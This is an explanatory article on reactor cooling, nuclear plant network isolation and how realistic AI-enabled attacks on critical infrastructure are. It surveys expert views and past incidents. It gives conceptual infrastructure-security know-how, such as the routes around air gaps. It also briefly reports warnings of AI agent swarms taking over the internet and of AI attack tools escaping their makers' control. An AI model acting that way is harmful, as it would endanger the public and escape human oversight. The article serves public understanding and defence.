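# Could an AI system disable a nuclear plant's cooling? Headlines about AI and critical infrastructure, and how realistic they are

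## How a reactor is cooled and what controls the cooling

Power stations, water works, pipelines and railways depend on computers that open valves, start pumps and switch circuits. Governments count these services as critical infrastructure because a long failure in any of them would harm the public, and they have worried for decades that attackers might reach the computers. Journalists now write that an AI system, or a person using one, could black out a city, contaminate its water or stop the cooling of a nuclear reactor. Much of this coverage concerns AI agents, which are AI models that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The model behind an ordinary chatbot becomes an agent once somebody connects it to software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again.

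A nuclear plant has several cooling systems. If one of them fails, the owner sells less electricity, but a lasting failure of another can melt the fuel.

### The path of the heat

Almost 70 per cent of the world's commercial power reactors are pressurised water reactors, or PWRs. Inside the fuel of a PWR, uranium atoms split (this is called fission), and the fragments heat the fuel as they slow down. Three bodies of water then carry the heat away. The heat passes from one to the next through the walls of metal tubes, which keep the water from mixing.

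The water that flows past the fuel is the primary coolant. According to the *Reactor Concepts Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), each of the pumps that drive it has a motor of 6,000 to 10,000 horsepower and moves roughly 100,000 gallons (380,000 litres) a minute. Pressure about 150 times that of the atmosphere keeps this water liquid, although it is far above its normal boiling point. It flows through narrow tubes in a tall vessel called a steam generator and heats a separate supply of water, the feedwater, outside the tubes. The feedwater boils, and its steam drives the turbine, which turns the electric generator. The tube walls keep the primary coolant and the feedwater apart, so the steam contains little or no radioactive material, which is useful in an emergency.

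Spent steam leaves the turbine for the condenser, a large vessel under vacuum. A third body of water, the circulating water, runs through tubes in the condenser and cools the steam back into liquid, which pumps return to the steam generator. The circulating water carries the waste heat to the sea, a river or a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. The NRC's *Reactor Concepts (R-100) Training Course* (2017) explains that steam plants in general need such a system. Cooling towers also stand beside coal-fired stations. A reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat, a common size for a big PWR, yields about 1,000 MW of electricity and releases the other 2,000 MW as heat into the sea, the river or the air.

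### Cooling towers and core cooling

If the cooling tower fails while the reactor is at full power, the circulating water can no longer carry away 2,000 MW of heat, the condenser stops condensing steam, and the operators have to reduce power or shut the reactor down. The plant loses electricity output, but the operators can still cool the fuel. According to the NRC manual, when the condenser has no circulating water, they can release steam from the steam generators directly into the air through relief valves. This continues to remove heat from the fuel as long as someone keeps adding water to the steam generators.

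A collapse at Vermont Yankee, an American nuclear plant, on 21 August 2007 supports this. The wooden supports of a cooling tower gave way, and a broken pipe spilled thousands of gallons of water. The plant had a boiling water reactor, which makes steam in the reactor vessel itself but needs a condenser just as a PWR does. Claims Journal (2007), an insurance trade publication, reported that the plant had run at half capacity since the collapse and that the state's public service commissioner thought it could return to full power within days. Photographs of the damage spread online and alarmed the public. An Associated Press story in the Sun Journal quoted the NRC's spokesman as saying that, for nuclear safety, "there was no real significance involved". The NRC (2007) wrote to Senator Edward Kennedy that the fallen portion had no safety function to protect the reactor.

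However, the NRC (2007) told another senator, Patrick Leahy, in a letter that one cell at the same site was safety-related, unlike the one that collapsed. The safety-related cell belonged to a standby system for use if the plant's ordinary service-water pumps became unavailable. So most cooling towers, and most of their parts, do not protect the fuel, but checking whether this is true of a particular plant requires looking at its drawings.

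If the core loses cooling, its fuel can overheat. The fuel sits in thin metal tubes called cladding. When the cladding gets hot enough, it reacts with steam, weakens and gives off hydrogen. The US limits for a loss-of-coolant accident, listed in NRC training material, require the cladding to stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) and the hydrogen to be no more than one per cent of what the whole core's cladding could produce. They also require long-term cooling, because a reactor keeps producing heat after operators shut it down.

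### Decay heat

Control rods absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of atoms that have already split keep producing heat. These fragments hold too many neutrons to be stable, so they go through a series of radioactive decays, each of which releases a little energy. Their combined heat is called decay heat. About 800 kinds of fragment contribute to it, according to *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat* (Yoshida, 2021), a commentary on the Fukushima accident. Some last seconds and others many years. *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (Gupta and Forget, 2026) puts decay heat at 6 to 7 per cent of a reactor's total power, or 180 to 210 MW for a 3,000 MW reactor.

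It falls quickly at first and then slowly. Engineers estimate the fall with a formula that carries the names of the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner. (The attribution is shaky. Argonne National Laboratory found that neither of the two papers that a standard reference cites for the formula appears to contain it, and that versions in the literature differ in their constant.) BYU's *Nuclear Safety*, a set of lecture notes from Brigham Young University, gives a version with the constant 0.066:

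P / P₀ = 0.066 × [ t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2) ]

P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and T is the time the reactor had run, both in seconds. A number raised to the power −0.2 is one divided by its fifth root.

For a 3,000 MW reactor that has run for a year, T is about 31.5 million seconds. Ten seconds after shutdown, the first term is 0.631 and the second is 0.032. Multiplying the difference, 0.599, by 0.066 gives 0.0396, or just under 4 per cent of full power. The same steps give the other rows.

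| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.96% | 119 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.07% | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.47% | 14 MW |

Eight hours after shutdown, the formula gives 0.64 per cent. This closely matches Yoshida's estimate, in which the heat starts at about 6.5 per cent and falls to a tenth of that over the same period. Yoshida also finds that the heat just after shutdown is almost the same whether the fuel has burned for one year or five, so the choice of one year matters little. For more precise work, engineers use official curves such as the American Nuclear Society's, which describes the heat from a single burst of fission as a sum of 23 exponential terms.

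The ten-second row understates the total heat, which is well above 119 MW at that point. For roughly the first 200 seconds, other sources of heat also matter, including residual fission sustained by delayed neutrons (*Improving Fission-product Decay Data for Reactor Applications*, 2022). In an example in the BYU notes, this fission still produces about 1.8 per cent of the earlier power after 100 seconds. By one hour, these other sources no longer matter.

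It takes about 2.26 megajoules to turn a kilogram of water that is already at its boiling point into steam at ordinary pressure. Fourteen megawatts is 14 megajoules every second, so a day after shutdown the core can boil away about 6 kilograms of water a second, or some 22 tonnes an hour. At that rate, a 500-tonne tank (an invented figure, for scale) would last most of a day. The core gives off more heat during the first day. Adding up the formula from shutdown to the 24-hour mark gives enough heat to boil about 730 tonnes, somewhat less than a third of an Olympic swimming pool. Starting with cold water would reduce the amount needed, because it absorbs more heat per tonne, while the heat already stored in the metal and the coolant would increase it.

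This amount of water is manageable, but with no cooling at all, a newly shut-down core can reach unsafe temperatures within hours or days, depending on the type of reactor. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer who writes for lay readers, notes that accidents in which a plant can't remove decay heat usually rank in risk assessments as the most likely way to expose the public to radiation. To harm a reactor through its cooling, an attacker would have to deprive it of water or power for hours while the operators tried to restore them.

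### Backups

According to the NRC manual, a PWR removes its decay heat in two stages after a normal shutdown. In the first, an auxiliary feedwater system pumps water from a storage tank into the steam generators, where it boils. The steam goes to the condenser, or into the open air if the condenser isn't working. Some plants can also use the steam to drive an auxiliary feedwater pump.

When the core no longer makes enough steam to keep cooling the plant this way, the operators switch to the residual heat removal system. Pumps send some of the primary coolant through a heat exchanger. A closed loop of clean water collects the heat there and passes it to the service water, which carries it to a river, the sea or another outlet. The pumps in this chain are separate from the huge ones that feed the condenser.

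A leak in the primary circuit requires a different response because the water around the fuel is escaping. Emergency core cooling systems replace it by injecting large amounts of cool water into the reactor. This water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the chain reaction from restarting. The NRC manual describes four such systems, which cover reactor pressures from high to low. Three rely on pumps, and each of these has two pumps, either of which can supply enough water alone. The fourth consists of water tanks pressurized with nitrogen. If the reactor pressure drops far enough, the nitrogen pushes the water in without electricity. When the main storage tank runs dry, pumps can collect the spilled water from the bottom of the building, cool it and return it to the reactor.

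The pumps need electricity, and a plant that has shut down no longer makes its own. Normally it draws power from the grid. If the grid is down, diesel generators on the site start and supply the emergency equipment. BYU also lists batteries and flywheels as emergency electrical systems. A flywheel is a heavy wheel on a coolant pump's shaft that keeps the pump turning for a while after the motor loses power.

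Natural circulation can move the primary coolant without a pump. Water heated by the fuel becomes lighter and rises to the steam generators, which stand higher than the core. There it gives up its heat and sinks back towards the core. This flow is far too weak to cool a reactor at power, but according to the NRC manual, it is sufficient to remove the heat once the reactor has shut down. It carries the heat only as far as the steam generators, which still need a supply of water.

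Analysts cannot put a full-size plant through an accident to see how well natural circulation works, so they rely on computer models and data from scaled-down facilities. Yacine Addad and his colleagues acknowledge this in Khalifa University's *Harnessing AI to ensure safety at nuclear power plants*, an article about their work on the reactors at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates. They are trying to measure how uncertain such models are when the pumps have stopped. That uncertainty is a reason for some caution about safety margins, but nothing in the article suggests that natural circulation itself is in doubt.

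This duplication follows the principle of defence in depth, which uses several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to a release of radiation. The principle applies to solid barriers as well as to pumps. The NRC counts three barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world: the fuel cladding, the walls of the primary circuit and the containment building. Defence in depth is vulnerable to common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several supposedly independent backups at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima in 2011.

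### What controls the pumps

A pump starts when an electrical signal closes its switch. How much a computer attack could do depends on where that signal comes from.

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or moves physical equipment. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes building automation and transport systems in it. The part of OT that matters for power stations is industrial control systems, which are the computers, controllers and networks that run a physical process such as pumping, heating or generation. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer, handles much of the moment-to-moment control by reading sensors and switching pumps, valves or motors. A PLC in charge of a water tank might read the level several times a second, start a pump when the level drops to one mark and stop it at a higher one. A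 screen in the control room shows the level and lets an operator change the marks or take over. The operator sees the sensor's reading rather than the tank itself, so a false reading can mislead both the operator and the controller.

A nuclear plant has a great many computers and controllers, and it helps to sort them by what would follow if they failed.

Office computers handle email, payroll, purchasing and documents. Breaking into them can expose secrets and cost a lot of money, but they do not run pumps. Operators separate office networks from plant networks with barriers of varying strength.

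Ordinary plant control keeps the station producing electricity. It regulates the feedwater, the turbine, the condenser and much else.

Safety systems shut the reactor down and cool it when something goes wrong. The most important is the reactor protection system, an independent system that shuts the reactor down automatically when measurements leave safe limits. Others include emergency core cooling and its power supply.

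The pressuriser, a tank of steam and water joined to the primary circuit, shows how the roles of plant control and protection differ. In routine operation, if the circuit's pressure drifts up, the controls spray cooler water into the steam, which condenses some of it and lowers the pressure. If the pressure drifts down, electric heaters boil a little more water to raise it. But if the pressure keeps falling and reaches a preset limit, the NRC manual explains, the reactor protection system trips the reactor, meaning it shuts the reactor down suddenly and automatically. If the pressure rises too high, relief valves open, followed by safety valves.

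An intruder who interfered only with ordinary control could therefore do real damage to the owner's business, and perhaps to equipment, but a large enough disturbance should trip the reactor, shutting it down automatically. The core then produces only decay heat, and the fuel depends on backup systems for cooling. A report that somebody "got into the control system" of a nuclear plant leaves out the most important fact if it doesn't specify whether that system ran the turbine or protected the reactor.

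### Older plants, digital plants and small reactors

Plants differ in how much of this equipment contains software. In an older analogue design, a sensor sends a voltage or current along its own wire, and relays (electrically operated switches) compare it with a limit and act if it crosses that limit. The circuit has no program that an intruder could rewrite remotely, so changing its behaviour requires physical access to the equipment. Digital equipment does the same job in software. It can check itself for faults and record far more data, and engineers can adjust it without rewiring, but an error or unauthorised change in the software may affect every unit that runs the same code.

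Few plants are purely analogue or purely digital. Charlie Nickerson, a nuclear cybersecurity specialist at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, told Lusk (2026), in *How Hollywood-Style "Break in" Rooms Are Securing the Future of Nuclear*, that every operating plant relies on a mix of sensors, control systems and data streams that nobody would have imagined three decades ago. But a plant can have modern displays and data networks and still trip its reactor through relays rather than a digital protection system.

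Developers of small modular reactors promise quicker construction and lower running costs. Part of the saving comes from more automation and smaller crews, and Lusk reports that modern designs also rely more on remote access. Remote access gives an attacker more possible ways in, and smaller crews leave fewer people on site to notice an attack. The laboratory's specialists test and argue the case for better defences, so they can be expected to stress the danger, but the reasoning does not depend on their having a stake in it.

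New designs can also make the fuel less dependent on computer-controlled equipment. Touran describes how some advanced water-cooled reactors hold large pools of water high in the building, so gravity can keep the core cool for a long time if the generators fail. Such a plant may have more software for an intruder to attack but rely less on its pumps and diesel generators after shutdown. A plant's age or number of computers is therefore a poor guide to the risk unless we also know which equipment in its design must still work after shutdown.

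## Three views of how realistic the threat is

In autumn 2026, Axios published Sabin's *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems, new research shows* (2026), and Futurism published Landymore's *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* (2026). Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water within a year* (2026) also included a shopping list.

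All three headlines claim that AI enables attackers to disrupt essential services, or soon will. None of them concerns reactor cooling, despite the word "Chernobyl". Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist whose warning Futurism reported, was comparing the scale of a possible crisis to Chernobyl, not predicting a nuclear accident. According to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*, his examples were an AI-enabled cyberattack on power infrastructure and an outage that disrupts the financial system for a week.

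The claim does not specify what would fail or who would attack. Some specialists say that a reactor's cooling, at least, is practically out of reach. Others think AI gives attackers the expertise they used to lack, which would make past safety a poor guide to future risk. A third group worries about people using AI to attack badly defended utilities, and regards talk of AI causing a catastrophe on its own as a distraction.

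### Reactor cooling is practically out of reach

The clearest statement on reactors comes from the British policy institute Chatham House. In *Cybersecurity of the civil nuclear sector*, Dias, Hakmeh and Messmer (2024) judged that there is "only a small possibility" that a cyber operation would cause a loss of control leading to a meltdown or a significant release of radiation. They reasoned that plants have redundant safety features, such as back-up cooling. The trade press found this reassuring. The Stack's *Nuclear sector lacks understanding of cybersecurity threat landscape thinktank warns* summed up the answer as "Probably not", and NS Energy linked the judgement to the industry's principle of defence in depth.

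The argument starts from the air gap, which means the network that runs a reactor is separate from the office network and has no connection to the internet. In June 2026 the Indian broadcaster NDTV gave the example of India's Kudankulam plant, where malware got into the administrative network in 2019 but did not affect the control systems.

An intruder who reached the controls would also have to disable the backups and keep them disabled for hours while staff worked to restore water and power.

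So an attacker has to succeed several times in a row. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance is one in ten of crossing the gap, one in ten of disabling the backups and one in ten of keeping them disabled for long enough. Multiplying these gives one in a thousand. But this is right only if success at one step makes the next no easier, and that assumption is the weak point of the argument. Unlike a burst pipe, an attacker can choose which backup to disable next, and the skill that gets someone past one barrier probably helps with another. The true chance could therefore be much higher than the result of multiplying.

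"Practically out of reach" is stronger than anything Dias and colleagues wrote. Their source for the redundancy is the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, so a sceptic could fairly ask for a more independent one. Dias and colleagues describe the nuclear industry as "still playing catch-up" on cybersecurity. The operator of Sellafield, a British nuclear waste site, pleaded guilty in June 2024 to criminal charges over gaps in its cybersecurity between 2019 and 2023. Dias and colleagues also warn that many small modular reactors can't have an air gap, because their operators need remote access, and that AI could give more people access to intrusion tools.

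They also worry about outcomes short of a meltdown. An attack might force a reactor to shut down, or cut off the external power used to cool nuclear storage, making it hard to control. A shutdown would deprive the grid of a large, steady supply of power. According to NS Energy, a nuclear plant's heavy rotating machinery also helps keep the grid's frequency and voltage within limits, so losing it can contribute to blackouts even when enough power is available.

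### AI supplies the missing expertise

Attacks that damage industrial equipment have been rare, and one explanation is that very few people could carry them out. Wilson (2026) writes in the Financial Times article *The AI cyber threat is already here* that such attacks used to require highly specialised knowledge and months of expensive planning. The makers of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, spent years on it and built a physical replica of the centrifuge systems for testing. If only a handful of teams can do this, most plants will have a clean record even if their defences are poor, and that record will stop being reassuring once more teams can do it.

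In early 2024, Tim Chase, then head of security at the data company Lacework, told NBC Los Angeles that AI could help "someone who lacks the skills and patience" attack industrial control systems (*'Cyber-physical attacks' fueled by AI are a growing threat, experts say*). He was especially concerned about the "mid-level hacker".

People who share his concern can now point to measured time savings. In a laboratory test by the contractor Booz Allen, a single AI run combined work that used to take several specialists days, Help Net Security reported in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026). Researchers at Claroty, an Israeli industrial security company, used AI to reproduce about half a year of research on industrial cooling systems in 28 minutes, according to Ynet's Hebrew-language article *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים*. Attackers had recently struck systems of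 this type in shops, but these systems have little in common with a reactor's cooling system. Repeating research is also easier than doing it for the first time, because the researchers already know what a right answer looks like. Even so, if an outsider could get similar help, much of the old barrier would be gone.

The argument also depends on defenders being slower than attackers. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, warned in August that a wave of newly found software flaws was months away and that "there won't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure". Business Today's *Things will "get a lot worse"* reports that he later urged the industry to "hold on for ~18 months", because he expects AI security tools to become cheap enough for developers to fix flaws before releasing their software. More than 100 signatories of an open letter made a similar appeal in August 2026, CBS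 News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*.

Eighteen months may be much too short for utilities. Many industrial systems are decades old, and better methods for writing new software won't repair them. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) explains that many operators lack staff and money, and that testing or updating their equipment can interrupt service. Steve Swick, a former security executive at the utility American Electric Power, told a press conference about AI-planned attacks that time was running out faster than his field had ever seen.

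Andreas Stuhlmüller, who heads the AI research company Elicit, put a date on his concern. In October 2026, days after hackers had overheated refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, he called it plausible that AI-powered attacks could target the power grid, financial systems, internet infrastructure or water supplies within a year. He advised people to prepare for two weeks of major disruption. Tom's Guide lists what he recommends:

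- at least 14 gallons (53 litres) of water per person and two weeks of food that keeps;
- enough cash for several weeks of expenses;
- a satellite internet connection and an emergency radio;
- backup power, at about $1,250 for a small set-up or $5,000 for one that might also run a refrigerator.

Amanda Caswell, who wrote the article, objects that he has presented no evidence for the one-year timeframe, and that taking over one type of internet-connected controller does not mean an attacker could easily take over a grid. Both objections seem right. He also commits himself to very little by saying "plausible" and "could target". The advice is easier to defend than the forecast, because storms and floods cut off many of the same services, so storing water is sensible even for a household that doesn't expect an AI attack.

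Officials at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, have expressed concern about reactors in particular. "There has been hacking of nuclear power plants," Fuming Jiang, who directs its Office of Safety and Security Coordination, told NDTV in June 2026. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that AI was already part of the design, safety and operation of nuclear plants, and thought the new element might be the scale of its use. But in the remarks NDTV quoted, neither man said that AI would let an attacker stop a reactor's cooling. NDTV itself added the warning about faster reconnaissance and automated targeting. The officials' remarks support the claim that hackers take an interest in nuclear plants and sometimes get into part of one, but not the much stronger claim that past safety no longer counts.

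Stuart Madnick, a professor of engineering systems at MIT who worries about physical attacks, told the NBC reporters that an attack needs capability, opportunity and motivation, and that attackers lacked only sufficient motivation. He believed that states could already do serious damage, but that an attack on another country's infrastructure would be tantamount to war. If he is right, AI adds little to what the most capable states can do. It could still matter a great deal by giving some of the same ability to criminals and small groups, who have less to fear from a war.

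More expertise can help an attacker understand an unfamiliar controller faster, but it does not connect an isolated network to the internet or drain a tank of emergency water. The threat is therefore more realistic for waterworks and local grids than for a reactor's cooling.

### People using AI against weak utilities

Robert Lee, who runs the US industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, told Wilson that the threat is "not as bad as people want to imagine" but "worse than most people realise". One example of what people imagine is a warning that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published two months earlier. In Wilson's summary, Amodei wrote that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

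Lee and others who share his view start with existing attackers. Charl van der Walt, head of security research at Orange Cyberdefense, part of the French telecoms group, tracks cases in which hackers steal data for sale or ransom. His team counted about 1,500 in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. The number of active groups rose from 33 to 114 between 2020 and 2025. Some of the hackers in this year's cases may have used AI tools, but the team found no attack that AI had run automatically. "AI technology is not driving the security problem; it is revealing the security problems," van der Walt says. Most of the growth came before AI agents worked well, which supports his view. But his figures cover extortion, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone tampers with pumps.

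In this view, AI mainly makes familiar methods cheaper. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that generative AI has not changed what attacks look like but has changed "how fast and how cheaply" attackers can carry them out. Its main example is phishing, in which attackers trick people into handing over their passwords. It cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times more likely to click on phishing emails written by AI than on conventional ones. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who stopped the WannaCry malware in 2017, told Wilson that few attackers will pay to develop an attack on an unknown software flaw "if they can just get in for free with phishing".

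The targets are often easy to attack. In August 2026, the NSA, the FBI and other US agencies warned that hackers were searching the internet for exposed PLCs of one widely used brand and using AI to prepare attack scripts. The agencies wrote, "This is not a theoretical risk — it is an active threat" (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*).

Lee thinks attacks have also become easier to repeat. At a briefing in November 2026, he said that from the 1980s until about 2021 infrastructure varied so much between countries and industries that attackers had to build each physically destructive attack separately. HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも*, a Japanese account of the briefing, gives his example of substations in Washington and Tokyo, which had different equipment and means of communication. He also fears that groups that attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 and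 2016 could feed what they learned into an AI model and attack on a larger scale, according to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești"*, a Romanian summary of the Financial Times article.

Lee therefore accepts much of the argument about expertise. He also expects attacks on operational technology to kill people, and told the Financial Times that he agrees with Amodei on this, though for different reasons. He objects to where attention goes. A short-staffed water company can take its controllers off the internet this month, but it can do nothing specific about a superhuman swarm. "Is defence doable? Yes," he says. "Can we win? Yes. Are we going to? No." Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, is harsher. In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), he dismisses arguments that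 AI could wipe out humanity as "sci-fi" and says they help AI companies recruit. He was talking about human extinction, however, and an AI agent damaging a power station on its own would be a much smaller event.

There are two reasons to doubt this view. First, Lee and van der Walt work for companies that sell protection against human attackers, so they have a reason to stress that threat, just as Amodei's company has reasons to stress the power of AI. Second, the absence of fully automated attacks so far is evidence from the past, and Stuhlmüller and Clinton think the past is no longer a good guide. Hutchins concedes part of this, since he suspects the most capable states of stockpiling tools for later and says that outsiders see "only what they use".

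### Four questions that divide them

Someone can consistently believe that a reactor's cooling is very hard to attack and that a small town's waterworks is easy to attack. Much of the disagreement is about which target matters and how fast things are changing.

**Can an attacker reach the controls?** Those who trust the reactor's defences expect that attackers can't reach the systems that protect and cool the core, though they are less confident about small reactors that need remote access. Those who stress expertise expect AI to multiply the number of capable people looking for a way in, so even good barriers will face more attempts. Lee thinks attackers can already reach the controls at many ordinary utilities.

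To cause the physical effect they intend, attackers would also need process knowledge, an understanding of how a particular plant behaves. By Dias and colleagues' reasoning, an attack on a nuclear plant would probably cause a shutdown and lost electricity, because the backups would still cool the fuel. If AI does replace specialists, it should also supply a growing share of the process knowledge, and attackers should become able to choose the damage they do. Lee expects deaths, but his prediction covers industrial systems in general.

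**What skill has AI shown?** The argument that AI supplies expertise depends most heavily on the answer. Its supporters expect test results to keep improving and real attackers to follow soon (Stuhlmüller expects this within a year). Van der Walt and the CSIS analysts expect AI to be used mostly for routine work such as phishing. Someone who trusts a reactor's isolation and backups to protect it can accept impressive test results without much alarm, unless the tests include barriers like those at a nuclear plant.

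**Does there have to be a human attacker?** Lee and van der Walt expect people to remain behind the attacks that matter now. Among those who worry about expertise, Chase had in mind hackers with better tools, while Amodei warns of agents that act on their own. The difference matters little to a reactor's defenders, because an agent on the internet would face the same air gap and backups as a person. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a case in between. According to Adevărul, his reasonable worst case is an attack with an AI component that accidentally escapes its makers' control and spreads through vulnerable systems around the world, probably without being fully automated.

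## Whether an attacker could reach a reactor's control systems

An outsider trying to interfere with a reactor's pumps over the internet has to get through several networks, and the innermost one should accept nothing from outside. Whether that is true at a particular plant depends on its wiring, what people carry into the building and, in some newer designs, whether staff need to send the reactor commands remotely.

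### How the networks are layered

American plants have the most detailed public guidance. The NRC's draft guide *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022) describes five levels of network, one inside another, and compares them with the physical zones of a site, which run from public ground through the offices and the guarded area to the vital area around the most important equipment.

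Level 4, the innermost, holds the computers that perform safety and security functions, along with any supporting equipment an attacker could use to disrupt those functions. Data may flow from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but not back. Other boundaries may need only a firewall, which admits or blocks traffic according to a set of rules.

The NRC issued the final guide in 2023 and released a draft of a further revision in June 2026. Operators may use another method if the NRC accepts it, and other countries have their own arrangements, so a real plant may not match the diagram.

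Data flows out of the protected area because engineers and others outside it need to see what the reactor is doing, including its temperatures and pressures. A one-way gateway, also called a data diode, is a hardware link that lets this data out but lets nothing in. It has a transmitter on the protected side and a receiver on the outer side. In an optical version, these are a light source and a light sensor at opposite ends of a fibre. Someone who had taken over every computer in the offices still couldn't send a command back along the fibre, because software can't make a light sensor emit light. A firewall gives weaker protection, since it can pass traffic both ways, and a badly written rule or a flaw in its software may let an intruder through.

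The gateway also stops an intruder from working by trial and error, as a hacker on an ordinary network can. Malware that somebody had carried in might send readings out through the gateway, but its makers couldn't reply with new instructions, so they would have to anticipate everything.

### What "air gap" leaves out

Strictly, an air gap means that a computer has no connection to any outside network, so data can cross only if a person carries it. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, a briefing from the US industry's trade association, some plants isolate their key systems with air gaps and others with "robust hardware-based isolation devices". Plants that use these devices still have a cable linking their key systems to other networks, but this makes little difference to a hacker on the internet if the device really lets data flow only outward.

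Protected computers sometimes need new software, which has to cross even a true air gap. The NRC's staff advise operators to check each update for known malware and make sure nobody alters it on the way in. Under the staff's guidance, a computer on a lower security level may not by default open a connection to a protected one on a higher level, but an operator can allow particular connections after justifying them and analysing the risk.

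The drawings may also show a gap that doesn't exist in the building, so the guide tells operators to trace every cable from a protected computer to its end and look for undocumented connections.

The NRC's staff are explicit that a one-way gateway alone does not give adequate protection. The routes around it fall into a few broad categories:

- Removable media, such as USB sticks. The makers of Stuxnet got their malware across an air gap in this way, according to The Verge's *Hacking nuclear systems is the ultimate cyber threat. Are we prepared?*
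- Maintenance laptops, which technicians connect directly to plant equipment. In a Swedish exercise that officials from the IAEA attended, one of the scenarios was a contractor's laptop that exposed a facility to malware.
- Suppliers, who provide equipment and software and often hold a plant's documents. Hackers took about 720,000 files from a partner of South Korea's nuclear operator in two attacks, the first in September 2020, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers breach South Korean nuclear power partner, leak sensitive data*.
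- Insiders. In 1992 a programmer deliberately infected the computer system of a nuclear plant in Lithuania with a virus, The Verge reports.
- Remote access, which some newer designs need in order to operate at all.

The Nuclear Energy Institute lists defences against attacks through USB sticks, laptops and insiders. Staff need authorisation to use a portable device for a specific task, they limit its movement from less secure to more secure equipment, and they scan it for viruses. People who work on digital plant equipment go through extra security screening, and colleagues watch for changes in their behaviour. These measures should stop most accidents and many attacks. But scanners look mainly for known malware, and the NRC's staff acknowledge that a new virus could get past them. The institute's claim that plants are "well protected" from attacks like Stuxnet is therefore weaker than its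 claim about network attacks, which rests on hardware.

### Four cases

Of the four best-known cases, the worm that infected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in January 2003 got furthest into a plant, though nobody had aimed it there. The worm, called Slammer, was a program that copied itself from machine to machine, and it was flooding networks around the world. The plant operator's firewall would have blocked it, but a consultant had a private line into the corporate network that bypassed the firewall. The worm came in along that line from the consultant's infected server, then spread to the plant's network.

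According to an NRC information notice (2003), the worm's traffic cut off the Safety Parameter Display System, which shows operators the reactor's most important measurements, for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant process computer was out for 6 hours and 9 minutes, but the functions that controlled and protected the reactor kept working.

Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers didn't know about it. In February 2002, the NRC had warned operators about outside connections that bypass their defences. The company's IT staff handled that warning without telling the plant's engineers. OODA Loop (2003) reported that the engineers believed a firewall protected their network. The company installed a firewall between its office and plant networks only after the infection.

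The NRC (2003) stressed in a press release that neither of the two systems affected safe operation and that its rules required safety-related systems to be isolated or to have "send-only" communication. The reactor was already shut down because workers had found a hole in the reactor vessel head the year before, and the display had an analogue backup that the worm could not affect.

Edward Markey, then a member of the House of Representatives, objected in a letter that the NRC has on file. He noted that the reactor had contained no fuel at the time and wrote that future worms "will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants". He also asked why plants ran the two systems if they had nothing to do with safety. An NRC spokesman told CBS News that operators use them to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, although they do not formally count as safety equipment. Markey's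 objection seems partly fair. The worm could not have stopped a pump, but during an accident the operators would have lost a familiar display and had to rely on its backup.

38 North's *Revisiting the 2014 Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power Hack* (2024) reports that South Korea's nuclear operator separated its internal network from the internet after hackers paralysed Korean banks and broadcasters in 2013. According to the same report, the company also separated the plant controls from the internal network and sealed the controls' USB ports. In December 2014, hackers sent nearly 6,000 emails carrying malware to more than 3,500 current and former nuclear workers within four days, DW's *Seoul* reported. Someone then posted stolen documents on Twitter and demanded that the company shut down certain reactors by Christmas. South Korean investigators blamed North Korea, which denied it.

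Accounts differ on how far the hackers got. In March 2015 a prosecutor said they had taken 94 items, mostly training material, from emails and online communities that current and former officials used, without directly breaking into the operator's network (Yonhap, *N. Korea behind nuke power plant data leakage*, 2015). 38 North describes disk-wiping malware that reached the operator's own systems through a previously unknown flaw in a Korean word processor. Both accounts could be right if the documents came from outside accounts and the malware hit the office computers of people who opened an infected attachment.

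The investigators concluded that the hackers had meant to make reactors malfunction but failed to break into the control systems. The operator said nuclear safety was unaffected. According to Power Magazine, the leaked files included drawings of cooling-system valves, but the operator said its reactor protection systems used analogue relays, which malware can't infect.

*Low-Risk 'Worm' Removed At Hacked South Korea Nuclear Operator*, a Reuters (2014) story carried by International Business Times, reported that authorities had found evidence of a low-risk worm on devices connected to some of the plants' control systems. Staff had already removed it, and inspectors found no harmful virus in the reactor controls. Still, the worm had reached those devices even though the company had deliberately separated its networks.

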